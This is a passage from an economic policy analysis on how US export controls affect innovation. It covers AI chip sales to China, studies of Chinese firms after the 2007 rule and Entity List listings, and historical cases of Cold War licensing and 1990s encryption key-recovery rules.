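1 ÷ 60 = 1.7 per cent

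A study of 30 companies that can only detect changes of about 31 percentage points would miss an effect this small. The effect could be much greater at a start-up whose chief engineer also fills in the licence applications, but most of these studies do not include start-ups without traded shares.

### Why research budgets do not show what engineers worked on

Total research spending is an even worse measure of the third possible harm, the engineering time that goes into weaker export versions of existing chips. Companies normally count the work of slowing a chip for China as research and development, just as they count the work of making a chip faster, so the total doesn't separate the two.

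Take a company with 1,000 engineers who each cost $300,000 a year. Its research budget is $300 million. A new export rule leads it to move 100 of them to a version for China:

| | Engineers on better chips | Engineers on the export version | Research budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 1,000 | 0 | $300 million |
| After moving 100 engineers | 900 | 100 | $300 million |
| After hiring 100 replacements | 1,000 | 100 | $330 million |

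In the second row, the company has moved a tenth of its engineers away from better chips, but its budget has not changed. In the third, the rule alone has raised its research spending by 10 per cent, which a study like CSIS's would count as more innovation. The 68 per cent increase after 2022 could therefore include work on the A800 and H800, although that was probably a tiny part of the total.

Patent counts have a similar problem. A company could add to its count by patenting a new way to verify a chip's location, even if it developed the method only to satisfy a regulator. Slowing the connections on an export chip might take months of testing and lead to no patent. Liu and colleagues' ratio of patents to past research spending comes closest to detecting diverted effort, because it would fall if engineers spent the same money on work that produced fewer inventions, but it would also fall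 if their projects became harder.

Hiring figures would help only if they showed what people were hired to do. Export lawyers are easy to classify from a job advertisement, but it is rarely clear from an advertisement for a chip engineer whether the work is for a new product or a restricted version of an old one.

### How a study could measure the effect

A better study would compare companies on either side of a legal threshold. Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen did this with French labour rules, many of which begin to apply when a company has 50 employees. They found unusually little innovation among companies just below the threshold. When demand for their products grew, these companies also increased their innovation less than others did, apparently because an invention that made them grow would bring them under the rules.

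Export controls could discourage improvement in the same way. If a company's best data-centre chip has a TPP of 4,700, a small improvement would take it over the 4,800 limit. When demand for AI chips rises, researchers could check whether companies with chips just below the limit improve them less than companies with chips well below it.

To compare chips on either side of the export-control limit, researchers would have to start with chips whose designs were complete before anyone outside the government knew where the limit would be. Whether one of those chips fell slightly above or below the limit would be closer to chance. Designers who know the limit can choose which side a chip falls on, as Nvidia did with the H20.

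The study would also need to separate the effects of paperwork from those of lost sales. The October 2023 rule could help, because it presumed approval of licences for many countries. Companies selling there had to do the compliance work but could expect to keep most of their sales. If their engineers moved away from new products, lost revenue probably wouldn't be the reason.

The most useful data would be engineers' hours, divided between new products, export versions and compliance. Suppose that companies just above a threshold reduced the share of hours they spent on new products from 90 to 84 per cent after a rule, while companies just below it went from 90 to 88 per cent. The estimated effect would be:

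(84 − 90) − (88 − 90) = −4 percentage points

This estimate would be too low if companies just below the threshold also moved engineers, for example to keep their next chip below it. A third group with products far below the threshold would help show whether that had happened.

Too few companies design AI chips for such a study to rely on them alone, so researchers could include makers of other controlled products with numerical limits, such as sensors, lasers and telecommunications equipment. Basker and Kamal used export records that include each product's control classification, and report that the share of US exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024. Those records would identify the companies, but only the companies know how their engineers spend their time. BIS could ask them for this information in a confidential survey and use it in the annual report on technological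 leadership that ECRA requires.

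## Do controls make the buyers innovate more?

Export controls can also change how much research the targeted country does. Losing a foreign supplier has two opposing effects on a company.

One effect of the controls is to slow the buyer's research. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, point out that in emerging economies imported technology usually adds to a company's own research instead of replacing it. If a key part is missing, projects stall, and higher costs reduce the profit that pays for research. An AI developer with half the chips can run only half as many experiments of a given size.

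The other effect rewards companies that can supply a substitute. Suppose a Chinese company could develop an AI chip for 100, and would earn 60 from it if it had to compete with Nvidia or 150 if it didn't. An export control that removes Nvidia as a competitor turns a loss of 40 into a profit of 50. Much of this reward goes to the new supplier, while the AI developer has to work with a worse chip. A control can therefore lead the new supplier to innovate more even if the buyer innovates less.

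### The 2007 rule on goods with military uses

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that controls encourage innovation. It studies a June 2007 BIS rule that required a licence for certain exports to China if the seller knew, or should have known, that the goods were for military use.

The draft rule covered 77 product groups. After public comments, BIS reviewed each group's military usefulness, how much of it the US exported and how much other countries supplied. It dropped 18 groups and controlled the other 59. The researchers compared Chinese firms that had imported any of the 59 before 2007 with firms that had imported only from the 18, and followed both until 2013.

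| Outcome for importers of controlled goods | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Controlled goods imported from the United States, by value | Down 89.5 per cent |
| Controlled goods imported from all countries, by value | Down 55.4 per cent |
| Research spending | Up 49.1 per cent |
| All patent applications | Up 41.3 per cent |
| Patent applications related to controlled goods | Up 65.1 per cent |
| Other patent applications | Up 41.6 per cent |
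| Inventors named on applications | Up 30.4 per cent |
| Sales | Down 3.4 per cent |

The three patent figures come from separate estimates on a transformed scale, so the total can rise by less than either of its parts. The firms sold slightly less than the comparison group but did more research, much of it unrelated to the goods they had lost access to.

Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods responded more narrowly. Their patent applications related to those goods rose by 361 per cent, to more than four times the earlier level, while their other applications did not change significantly. The increase was only 0.07 applications per supplier a year, which implies a very low starting point:

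0.07 ÷ 3.61 = 0.019

Before the rule, about one supplier in 50 filed a related application each year. Afterwards, about one in 11 did, or roughly 90 more applications a year across the 1,321 affected suppliers. The researchers identified suppliers from 2014 tax invoices because they had no earlier ones. The sample could therefore include firms that started selling a controlled product only because their research had succeeded, which would exaggerate the effect.

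Exporters gave up lawful sales as well as prohibited ones. They needed a licence only for military uses, but smaller American companies in particular struggled to tell which Chinese firms had military ties. According to Liu and colleagues, many avoided any sale that might be legally risky. The rule also created the validated end-user permissions that Samsung and SK Hynix later used for their Chinese factories, but most Chinese firms could not meet the requirements. If this over-compliance caused much of the fall in imports, it also caused some of the extra Chinese research, including research by civilian firms that BIS had not meant to restrict.

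The patent results are more reliable than the 49.1 per cent increase in research spending. When the researchers matched each affected firm with a very similar one, the effect on patents remained significant but the effect on research spending did not. The number of applications that China's patent office later granted also rose, so the increase in patents does not seem to consist of copied inventions.

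Chinese government policy could explain part of the result. In 2006 Beijing adopted a science plan that called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. BIS had kept controls on the goods with the greatest military value, including semiconductors. If Beijing was directing money to the same goods, the researchers' method would attribute some of that money's effect to the American rule.

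### Does the 2007 result apply to AI chips?

An AI developer has fewer ways to adapt than most of the firms in that study. A manufacturer that loses one imported component can often redesign its product around another. A company training a large model needs thousands of advanced processors, and a Chinese firm designing them needs an advanced foundry, chipmaking equipment and fast memory. The United States restricts all of these, whereas the 2007 rule let Chinese firms buy most of what they needed for research.

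CSIS cites a September 2024 analysis by Bernstein Research that compared China's progress with its targets from 2015. Bernstein expected China to beat its targets for chip design and manufacturing but perhaps miss those for equipment and materials. The difficulty of the technology predicted progress better than the severity of the controls did.

Patent counts are also a poor measure of how far a company is behind the leading product. A firm could file 41 per cent more applications and still be five years behind. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra research led to lasting improvements in technology or productivity.

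The enormous size of China's AI chip market also points towards a stronger response today, because a successful substitute would earn far more than most of the products controlled in 2007. But importers in the 2007 study could not fully replace the American goods they lost, whereas Bonnet and colleagues found that other countries' equipment exports to China rose sharply after the recent controls. Those imports reduced the immediate need for Chinese tools.

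The 2007 result is therefore good evidence that losing American goods can lead Chinese firms to do more research, but much weaker evidence about how soon that research would produce a competitive AI chip.

### What happened to companies on the Entity List?

Hayakawa and Yang studied manufacturing and information technology companies traded in Shanghai or Shenzhen from 2015 to 2022. They matched companies that BIS had added to the Entity List with similar companies that were not on it. Being added to the list had no significant effect on research spending. Total assets fell by about 6 per cent, while government subsidies rose by about 23 per cent.

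Earlier studies, including one by Anwar and colleagues, found that listed Chinese companies became more innovative. Some of these studies measured research spending as a share of total assets, which rises when assets fall even if research spending stays the same. For example, if a company keeps spending 6 on research while its assets fall from 100 to 94, the share rises from 6 to 6.4 per cent. Hayakawa and Yang suggest that this explains some of the earlier results. Their own finding on assets disappeared when they used a different method, but neither method showed an increase in research.

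They also compared companies whose suppliers faced case-by-case review with those whose suppliers faced a presumption of denial. Research spending did not change significantly in either group. Companies under case-by-case review built up larger inventories, probably because they feared stricter treatment later. Those under a presumption of denial received more subsidies. The more lenient policy seems to have encouraged stockpiling, and the same could happen with H200s.

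Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, used financial data from 2012 to 2024 on 149 private and publicly traded companies listed under U.S. export controls. On average, listing reduced revenue by 58 per cent, employment by 33 per cent and total assets by 36 per cent. It had no significant effect on profit or on the solvency ratio, which measures a company's ability to meet its debts.

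These companies seem to have survived by becoming smaller, but the sample left out any that failed quickly, because a company needed at least three years of accounts after being added to the list to be included. Only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese entries on the list had enough data. Albertson and colleagues did not measure research spending, but it would be hard to maintain after such a large fall in revenue. If a company's revenue fell from 100 to 42 and it still spent 10 on research, the share of revenue going to research would rise from 10 to 24 per cent.

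In another study, Cao and colleagues found that Chinese companies added to the list between 2013 and 2019 filed 9.9 per cent fewer patent applications, or 14 per cent fewer after adjusting for quality. The whole decline came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. Chinese companies in fields that supplied technology to the restricted fields filed slightly more patents, much as the suppliers did after 2007.

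### Why the studies disagree

The 2007 rule restricted products, while the Entity List restricts companies. If no Chinese firm can easily buy an American component, the developer of a substitute can sell to all of them. If BIS lists one company, the developer may gain only one customer, because that company's rivals can still buy the American component. A listed company also loses access to nearly all American goods at once, and its customers may leave because they doubt it can still deliver.

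The comparison groups differ too. BIS added 411 Chinese organisations to the list between 2018 and 2022, so unlisted companies had good reason to fear being added next. If they also increased their research, comparing them with listed companies would show little difference even though the controls had affected both.

Subsidies make the results harder to interpret. A company might keep its research budget unchanged because the controls did it little harm, or because the state replaced the money it lost. In the second case, Chinese taxpayers bear part of the cost, and the subsidy may use money that would have funded other research.

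Timing could explain some of the remaining disagreement. Liu and colleagues followed firms for six years after the rule, and the increase in innovation grew over time. Hayakawa and Yang could follow listed companies for only about a year after listing. A company can change its research budget in that time but is unlikely to develop a new chip.

None of these studies covers a Chinese company deciding whether to buy a licensed H200 or a Huawei chip. Hayakawa and Yang's sample excludes Huawei, which does not trade on either exchange. Huawei's research spending rose from 131.6 billion yuan in 2019, when BIS listed it, to 161.5 billion in 2022, but that spending was already growing quickly before the listing.

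### Was China already trying to replace American chips?

China set targets for replacing foreign chip technology well before the current controls. A 2015 government roadmap called for Chinese equipment to make up 30 per cent of the tools used to make fairly advanced chips by 2025. It also called for a Chinese machine for extreme ultraviolet lithography, the most advanced way of printing circuits, by 2030.

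Research spending by China's largest publicly traded equipment makers grew very quickly both before and after the United States tightened its controls. Growth slowed somewhat after 2021, according to CSIS. China also came to dominate solar cell production without any American export controls to encourage it. Selling China more chips would therefore not necessarily have persuaded it to stop developing its own.

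American restrictions did make the policy more urgent. In April 2018 Washington cut off sales of American chips to ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company. Beijing later told local governments to do everything they could for the chip industry. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC began replacing its American suppliers, with more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers working on the project full-time. No significant American controls applied to YMTC at the time, so it acted out of fear of future ones.

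The controls also made it harder for Chinese companies to act on that urgency. Until October 2022, Chinese equipment makers could generally buy American parts and expertise, but the new rules took away much of that access. CSIS concludes that controls have both helped and hindered Chinese firms, in different ways and at different times. In 2023, Chinese equipment makers still supplied only about 10 to 15 per cent of their home market.

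### Do licensed sales keep buyers dependent?

Supporters of licensed sales argue that blocking these sales gives Chinese chipmakers money and customers. Jensen Huang repeatedly complained that the controls forced an American company to give up a $50 billion market to Huawei (Baptista and Pan, 2026, *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*).

The argument rests largely on software. Most AI developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and would have to adapt and retest them to use another company's chips. As long as Chinese developers keep using CUDA, they postpone that work, and Huawei has fewer customers to find faults in its own system, CANN.

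In April 2026 DeepSeek released its V4 model, optimised for Huawei's Ascend chips and CANN software. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026), Huawei's engineers worked with DeepSeek before the launch. Alibaba and Tencent offered the model within hours, and the price of Huawei's newest chip reportedly rose by about 20 per cent. A company that has already adapted its software to Huawei's chips has less reason to return to Nvidia.

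Sales create dependence only if buyers expect them to continue. Suppose that a Chinese company values a year's supply of Nvidia chips at 100 and a year's supply of Huawei chips at 70. It must adapt its software to one of them in advance, and will have nothing if that supply fails. If Huawei can certainly deliver, the company should choose Nvidia only if the chance of an interruption, q, is low enough:

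100 × (1 − q) > 70, so q < 0.30

After the repeated interruptions to H20 and H200 sales, a buyer could reasonably put the risk above 30 per cent. Large companies can afford to support both systems, which also makes them less dependent on Nvidia. Writers in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, warn that if the market repeatedly opens and closes, China could still get advanced chips from time to time while American companies lose the steady market that would encourage them to invest in research.

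### The case against supplying scarce computing power

Opponents of the sales argue that Chinese AI companies' biggest shortage is computing power. Huawei's chips can run trained models, but in early 2026 Chinese companies still depended on Nvidia to train large ones, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026). In July, analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) said that H200 imports could ease this shortage while Chinese chipmakers caught up. On that view, the sales would support China's self-sufficiency policy instead of weakening it.

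Even a limited number of H200s is a lot of computing power. At the published ratings, 200,000 of them have the same total processing performance as about 1.3 million H20s:

200,000 × 15,832 ÷ 2,368 = 1.34 million

Beijing's behaviour offers some support to both sides. In January 2026 Chinese officials temporarily froze H200 purchases, then said they would approve them only in special cases, such as for university laboratories. They also considered requiring H200 buyers to buy a certain proportion of Chinese chips. Officials feared that a surge of imports could slow Huawei, Cambricon and other domestic suppliers, according to IBTimes UK's *China Moves to Rein in NVIDIA H200 Chips*. That suggests they took the dependence argument seriously, although they also had security concerns.

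In July Beijing told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s. Each company had to state how many it wanted, why it wanted them, and why a Chinese chip would not meet its needs, and the total might be below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The companies therefore had Chinese paperwork to complete as well as the work for the American licence.

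H200 deliveries had begun by August, but companies had to keep most of their American-licensed allowance outside mainland China, according to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. A company could therefore train models on H200s abroad and still need Chinese chips for its data centres at home. If Beijing can enforce this division, licensed sales relieve the shortage of computing power without taking much business from Huawei, which is close to the opposite of what supporters of the sales intended.

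### Can Chinese suppliers meet the demand?

Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier, according to figures from the research firm IDC that Baptista and Pan obtained. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000. Nvidia had 34 per cent of the market, Huawei 28 per cent, Alibaba's chip unit 7 per cent and Cambricon 5 per cent.

Industry executives give very different accounts. Huang said Nvidia's share had fallen to zero, while Huawei's Eric Xu said Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). IDC did not specify which Nvidia products it counted, so its figure may include smuggled chips and weaker products that need no licence. Xu may also have been counting later months or sales by value.

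IDC's growth rates imply that total shipments rose by roughly 5 per cent over the year. Chinese suppliers therefore more than made up for Nvidia's lost units, but not necessarily for the lost computing power, because their chips are generally weaker.

Chinese suppliers are also spending more on research. The table converts yuan at about 6.7 to the dollar.

| Company | Quarter | Research spending | Change over a year |
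|---|---|---|---|
| Cambricon | To September 2026 | $78 million | Up 74 per cent |
| Hygon | To September 2026 | $269 million | Up 49 per cent |
| Nvidia | To July 2026 | $7.1 billion | Up 64 per cent |

Cambricon's figures come from ITHome's *寒武纪 2026 年第三季度归母净利润 14.04 亿元，同比增长 147.74%* (2026), and those of Hygon, another Chinese processor company, from City News Service's *Hygon Posts 38% Surge in Q3 Profit on Domestic Chip Demand*. The increases are consistent with a protected market encouraging research, but the worldwide AI boom could also explain much of them, since Nvidia's spending grew at a similar rate. Nvidia also spent about 20 times as much as the two Chinese companies combined.

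Manufacturing is a more immediate limit than research or demand. Huawei expected about $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, and aimed to make about 750,000 of its newest chips. Tom's Hardware expected even that to fall short of demand, because SMIC gets far fewer working chips from each silicon wafer than TSMC does. Cambricon's revenue doubled in the quarter to September but reached only 3.53 billion yuan, while analysts had forecast 6.26 billion. Limited manufacturing capacity and a shortage of memory chips held back its growth, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *季度营收远低于预期 中国晶片制造商寒武纪产能受限拖累增长* (2026).

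These shortages weaken the dependence argument for now. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, an H200 sold to Alibaba mostly adds to China's computing power and takes little revenue from Huawei. The sale may still keep some developers on CUDA. Once Chinese factories can meet demand, each H200 sold there is more likely to replace a Chinese chip.

That may take several years. SMIC plans to increase its advanced production fivefold over two years, but its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said the industry expected a severe shortage of manufacturing capacity in 2027, lasting until at least mid-2028, according to Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026). By then the H200 will be more than four years old, and American companies would probably need permission to sell a newer chip to win those customers back.

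## What did earlier controls on computers and encryption do to companies?

Most studies of recent controls follow companies for only a few years, and none measures how companies divide their engineers' time. But American companies have needed export licences since the start of the Cold War. Some of the older rules were meant to change how companies organised themselves, and one made research plans a condition of exporting.

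### The distribution licence

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. American companies also needed licences to sell many products to friendly countries, where a buyer might resell them. Merrill estimated in *Operation and Effects of U.S. Export Licensing for National Security Purposes* that licences covered about $62 billion of exports in 1985, or nearly 40 per cent of US manufactured exports. About 96 per cent of licensed exports went to Western countries.

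A company could apply for a separate licence for each sale. Companies filed roughly 130,000 such applications in the 1985 financial year, more than four times as many as BIS processed in 2025. For licences approved in April 1986, companies waited an average of 54 days between posting the application and receiving the answer. The Commerce Department's own average was half that, because it counted only the time after it had logged an application.

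A distribution licence spared a company most of this work. It allowed repeated shipments to a list of approved foreign buyers and resellers, called consignees, and could replace thousands of individual licences. Companies held about 650 of these licences in 1985 and used them for about $22 billion of exports.

In the late 1970s the Commerce Department had almost stopped checking how companies used their export licences. In May 1985 it announced much stricter rules, to take effect that July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1985). The rules required licence holders and their consignees to run internal control programmes, screen each transaction for banned buyers and signs of diversion, train staff, and keep records for the licence holder and the US government to inspect.

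Merrill surveyed 107 licence holders a year later. The table compares their average compliance costs with their average exports under the licence.

| Company's annual US sales | Compliance cost | Exports under the licence | Cost as a share of exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $25 million | $21,000 | $2 million | 1.05 per cent |
| $25 million to $250 million | $76,000 | $25 million | 0.30 per cent |
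| Over $250 million | $649,000 | $100 million | 0.65 per cent |

Small companies paid the largest share, as expected when some costs are fixed. Large companies probably paid a larger share than medium-sized ones because they also had to supervise sales by their foreign subsidiaries, which the table leaves out.

Merrill estimated that the rules had raised the total cost for all licence holders more than fivefold, to about $100 million a year. The averages support that total. The sample included 44 small, 39 medium-sized and 23 large companies, and held about 18 per cent of all distribution licences:

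(44 × $21,000) + (39 × $76,000) + (23 × $649,000) = $18.8 million

$18.8 million ÷ 0.18 = $104 million

The companies employed 747 people who spent at least a fifth of their time on export compliance, equivalent to at least 1.4 full-time employees per company. Most companies had no separate budget for this work, so the costs are partly guesses.

The rules also changed whom companies sold through. In one year, the licence holders in the survey lost or removed 1,175 of their 3,686 consignees, or 32 per cent. Of the departures for which they gave a reason, about 40 per cent were due to the cost of compliance or the consignee's refusal to comply. The great majority of the consignees that left were independent firms.

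Most of these firms kept buying American goods under other licences or through an approved subsidiary. Merrill estimated that all licence holders together lost about $450 million in business over three years, or less than 1 per cent of their exports under the licence. Most holders thought the licence was worth this loss, though for small companies the losses came much closer to outweighing the benefits.

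### Toshiba Machine and Japanese compliance programmes

In March 1987 it emerged that Toshiba Machine, a Japanese toolmaker, had illegally sold precision milling machines to the Soviet Union. The Los Angeles Times article *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* puts the sale at $17 million. The much larger Toshiba Corporation, which owned 50.8 per cent of the toolmaker, faced far heavier consequences than the loss of one sale.

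The US government suspended Toshiba's general permission to buy sensitive American goods until it was satisfied with the company's internal controls, Tech Monitor reported. Congress was also considering banning all Toshiba exports to the United States for up to five years. Those exports were worth about $3.4 billion a year, 200 times the value of the illegal sale.

Toshiba responded with a compliance programme, which The Christian Science Monitor described in *TOSHIBA*. The company sorted 200,000 products and 400,000 parts into eight levels of sensitivity and its customers into three groups. A computer checked each combination of product and customer, and staff decided the borderline cases. All 71,000 employees took a short course on the CoCom rules.

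A spokesman for NEC, another Japanese electronics company, said that a system like Toshiba's cost too much and would be useless if staff did not apply it properly. Applied Materials' mistaken checklist was a later example of an expensive system failing in this way. But Toshiba's programme made financial sense if it even slightly reduced the company's chance of losing the American market.

The Japanese government then spread the practice to other companies. By about 1990, nearly 2,200 had set up internal control programmes, and the trade ministry had approved nearly 700 of them, according to the Nomos Corporation. Evidence of an approved programme helped a company's licence applications. The ministry also raised its export control staff from 40 to 103 within about a year.

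### The $9.3 billion estimate

In January 1987, before the Toshiba Machine scandal, a National Academies panel published an estimate that controls had cost the US economy $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985. Finan, in *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls*, explains the calculation:

| Component | Billions of dollars | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sales to Western countries | 5.9 | Loss rate of about 10 per cent, adjusted by judgement |
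| Lost sales to the Soviet bloc | 1.4 | An assumed 10 per cent share of a $14.4 billion market |
| Administration | 0.5 | Survey of exporters |
| Lost research spending | 0.5 | Research as an average share of sales |
| Refused licences | 0.5 | Value of the refused sales |
| Lost profit | 0.5 | Average profit margin on lost sales |

The 10 per cent loss rate came from one product group, analytic instruments containing microprocessors. The Commerce Department removed licence requirements for about half the categories of these instruments in April 1984, then reimposed most of them around the end of the year. Finan's firm compared exports before and after each change, allowing for exchange rates, prices and foreign industrial production. Exports were about 7 per cent higher than expected after the first change and 12 per cent lower after the second.

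Finan then applied a 10 per cent loss to all individually licensed exports to CoCom countries. He used a higher rate for other Western countries, half the rate for bulk licences and a tenth of it for related goods that needed no licence application. He described the result as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

The evidence for the loss rate was weak. The estimated increase was only 1.33 times its standard error and the estimated decrease 1.82 times, both below the usual threshold of about two. The estimated decrease also relied on just two quarters of data after the rules tightened. Instruments with many foreign competitors may have lost more sales than products only American companies could make.

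The total also counts some money twice, because the lost research spending and lost profit would both have come largely out of the lost sales. Leaving out research spending and profit reduces the total to $8.3 billion. The job figure is the $7.3 billion of lost exports multiplied by an average of 25,800 jobs per billion dollars.

Finan still considered his estimate conservative, because it left out small companies that never tried to export and the cost of storing goods while waiting for a licence. Pentagon officials attacked the panel's conclusions, and Stephen Bryen argued that weaker controls would give the Soviet Union direct access to American technology, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Curbs Backed* (1987). Finan's estimate covers only costs, so it can't be used to test that claim.

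Economists have a different objection to treating lost sales as a national loss. Workers and factories that do not produce one export can usually produce something else, though less profitably. Elwell (2000), in *Export Controls*, suggested that the economy loses 5 to 35 per cent of the value of lost export sales. For the $7.3 billion of lost exports, that would be $0.4 billion to $2.6 billion.

Finan estimated that research spending in the affected industries fell by only 1 to 2 per cent, even assuming that companies cut research in proportion to lost sales. Because the estimate relies on that assumption, it does not show that controls reduced research. ITIF made the same assumption in its much later model of losing the Chinese market.

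### Computer limits that kept rising

In the 1990s, the government decided which computers needed a licence based on their theoretical speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). TPP also measures theoretical speed. In January 1996 the government raised the licensing threshold for most exports from 1,500 to 2,000 MTOPS, according to Johnson (2000). It kept stricter rules for 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel.

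Ordinary processors soon made such limits outdated. If computers double in speed every 18 months, the successor to a 500 MTOPS machine will reach the 2,000 MTOPS limit within three years. Buyers could also connect ordinary machines into a cluster, which the Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* counts as a high-performance computer.

The limit for countries such as China and Russia reached 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000. Five months later the government tripled it to 85,000, in the sixth revision of the computer controls since 1993. The Bureau of Export Administration's (now BIS) *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) attributed the change to rapid advances in computing.

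The 1996 decision relied on a Stanford University study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart. They looked for the lowest workable limit by studying which computers foreign countries could build themselves and which were "uncontrollable" because they were too widely available. Restricting computers below that limit would burden American sellers without keeping the computing power from foreign buyers.

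*Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), concluded that the study lacked evidence that the computers were uncontrollable and had not examined how countries of concern might use them for military purposes. Restricting a computer that is easy to buy can still be worthwhile if the restriction delays a weapons programme or raises its cost.

The higher limits greatly reduced licensing work. According to GAO, applications for high-performance computers fell from 459 in the 1995 financial year to 125 in 1997, and approvals fell from 395 to 42. The approval rate fell from 86 per cent to 34 per cent, probably because the sales that still needed licences were harder to approve, though some of the 1997 applications may have been pending.

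Companies took over some of the work from the government. They now had to establish whether a buyer in a restricted country was civilian or military, and keep records of the users of every exported computer above 2,000 MTOPS. These checks did not stop exporters from illegally sending 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

Congress then required companies to notify the Commerce Department of certain planned exports, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999). According to a speaker at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, the government demanded a full licence application in more than 10 per cent of these cases. Raising the limit therefore did not permanently free companies from government review.

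Companies had good reason to lobby for higher limits, since each new generation of products could bring more of their sales under the controls. Elwell reported that businesses were pressing harder for looser controls because other countries increasingly did not impose the same restrictions. Computer companies also took part in discussions with Congress about the notification rules. The effect of lobbying is hard to separate from that of technical progress, which would eventually have forced the government to raise the limits.

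### Export-grade encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the end of 1996, the United States generally allowed companies to export encryption with keys of up to 40 bits, with exceptions for banks and some other users. It set no limit on the strength of products sold at home.

Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys as 40-bit keys. In January 1997 someone broke a 40-bit key in 3.5 hours by trying combinations. At the same speed, a 56-bit key would have taken about 26 years. A network of nearly 100,000 personal computers later broke a 56-bit key in less than a day.

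A company could make a version of its product with strong encryption for Americans and one with weak, "export-grade" encryption for everyone else, but most companies did not want to pay for two versions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*. If they sold the weaker version everywhere, export controls made American customers less secure too. Nvidia's China-specific chips did not have this effect, because the company kept selling its best products in the United States.

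### A licence condition that directed research

In December 1996 the government allowed companies to export 56-bit encryption for two years if they committed to developing or selling products with key recovery. These products let a trusted person or organisation give others, including officials with legal authority, a spare key to decrypt the data.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) required each company to submit a plan with milestones for adding key recovery to its products. Officials judged the plan partly by how much key-recovery research and development it included. Export permission lasted six months at a time, and renewal depended on progress against the plan. A company whose research fell behind could therefore lose permission to export a different, finished product.

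The bureau estimated that each plan would take 40 hours of paperwork and each progress report eight, so a plan and four reports would take 72 hours. That is a trivial amount for a large software company, but the estimate didn't include the engineering work.

Whoever held the product's spare keys also had to protect them against theft and provide them within two hours of a lawful government request. The bureau could require information about the criminal records and credit histories of the staff who handled them. A customer could hold its own spare keys only with the bureau's approval.

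Several companies developed key recovery technology. According to Washington Technology (1997), IBM added it to its SecureWay products, Hewlett-Packard developed its International Cryptographic Framework, and Trusted Information Systems had a system called RecoverKey. These and other companies promoted the technology through a group called the Key Recovery Alliance.

Companies promised key-recovery products much faster than they delivered them. By autumn 1997, 40 companies had filed plans and the government had approved 32, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption*. Only eight companies had submitted products for review, and the government had approved four of those products. In a speech reproduced in Young's *BXA, UK Ban, McCain-Kerrey* (1998), William Reinsch, the head of the bureau, said the number of approved plans had reached 47 by February 1998.

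Nine months is a short time to develop a product, so the low count does not show that companies were breaking their promises. But they had a strong incentive to do just enough to pass each review. If a company earned $10 million a year from 56-bit exports and could satisfy officials by spending $1 million on key recovery, the spending would be worthwhile even if nobody bought the resulting product.

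### Did customers want key recovery?

Many businesses wanted a way to recover their own encrypted files if an employee lost the key or left the company. Richard Power, an analyst at the Computer Security Institute, told Washington Technology that key recovery had a "great future" for this reason.

Still, customers did not necessarily want the government's version. A company that backs up its own keys can decide who holds them and when to use them. It has much less reason to keep spare keys for live communications, because it can send a lost message again. Companies told the bureau that recoverable products had no market, and they feared that nobody would buy encryption whose keys the US government could obtain.

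Businesses also disagreed with the government about foreign competition. In a 1997 survey, Trusted Information Systems found 656 foreign encryption products from 29 countries. The bureau replied that American products were generally better and still dominated the market. The count does not settle the dispute, because many of the foreign products may have been weak or had few users.

Network Associates, an American company, found a way around the rules. It could not export its program PGP, which used 128-bit encryption without key recovery, but the rules did not restrict printed books, even if they contained the program's code. In 1998 the company announced that a Swiss firm had developed its own version from a published book, without technical help from Network Associates. A Dutch firm then sold that version under the PGP name.

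### How the policy ended

Companies lobbied against the policy while working under it. In March 1998, more than 100 companies and organisations formed a coalition to oppose mandatory key recovery and export controls on strong encryption. The coalition included some members of the Key Recovery Alliance, so the same company could be paying engineers to develop key recovery and lobbyists to oppose the rules that gave it a reason to do so.

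The government relaxed its encryption controls in stages. Commerce Secretary William Daley said in 1998 that the policy was right but its implementation had failed. That September the administration announced that companies could export 56-bit products without key recovery to all but seven countries. In December the Bureau of Export Administration abolished the development plans and six-month reviews. New rules in January 2000 allowed exports of much stronger encryption without key recovery, with some exceptions.

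Key recovery survived because companies still had reasons to back up their own keys, so some of the engineering was useful even without the rule. But companies had also spent effort on government access and progress reports that their customers had not requested. No source gives the total number of engineers or the amount of money involved, so even this case does not show how much research the condition displaced.

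The weaker export products caused problems long after the limits ended. The 1996 rule offered fast approval to mass-market software that used public keys of no more than 512 bits to set up a secure connection. Many websites and browsers kept code that supported such keys.

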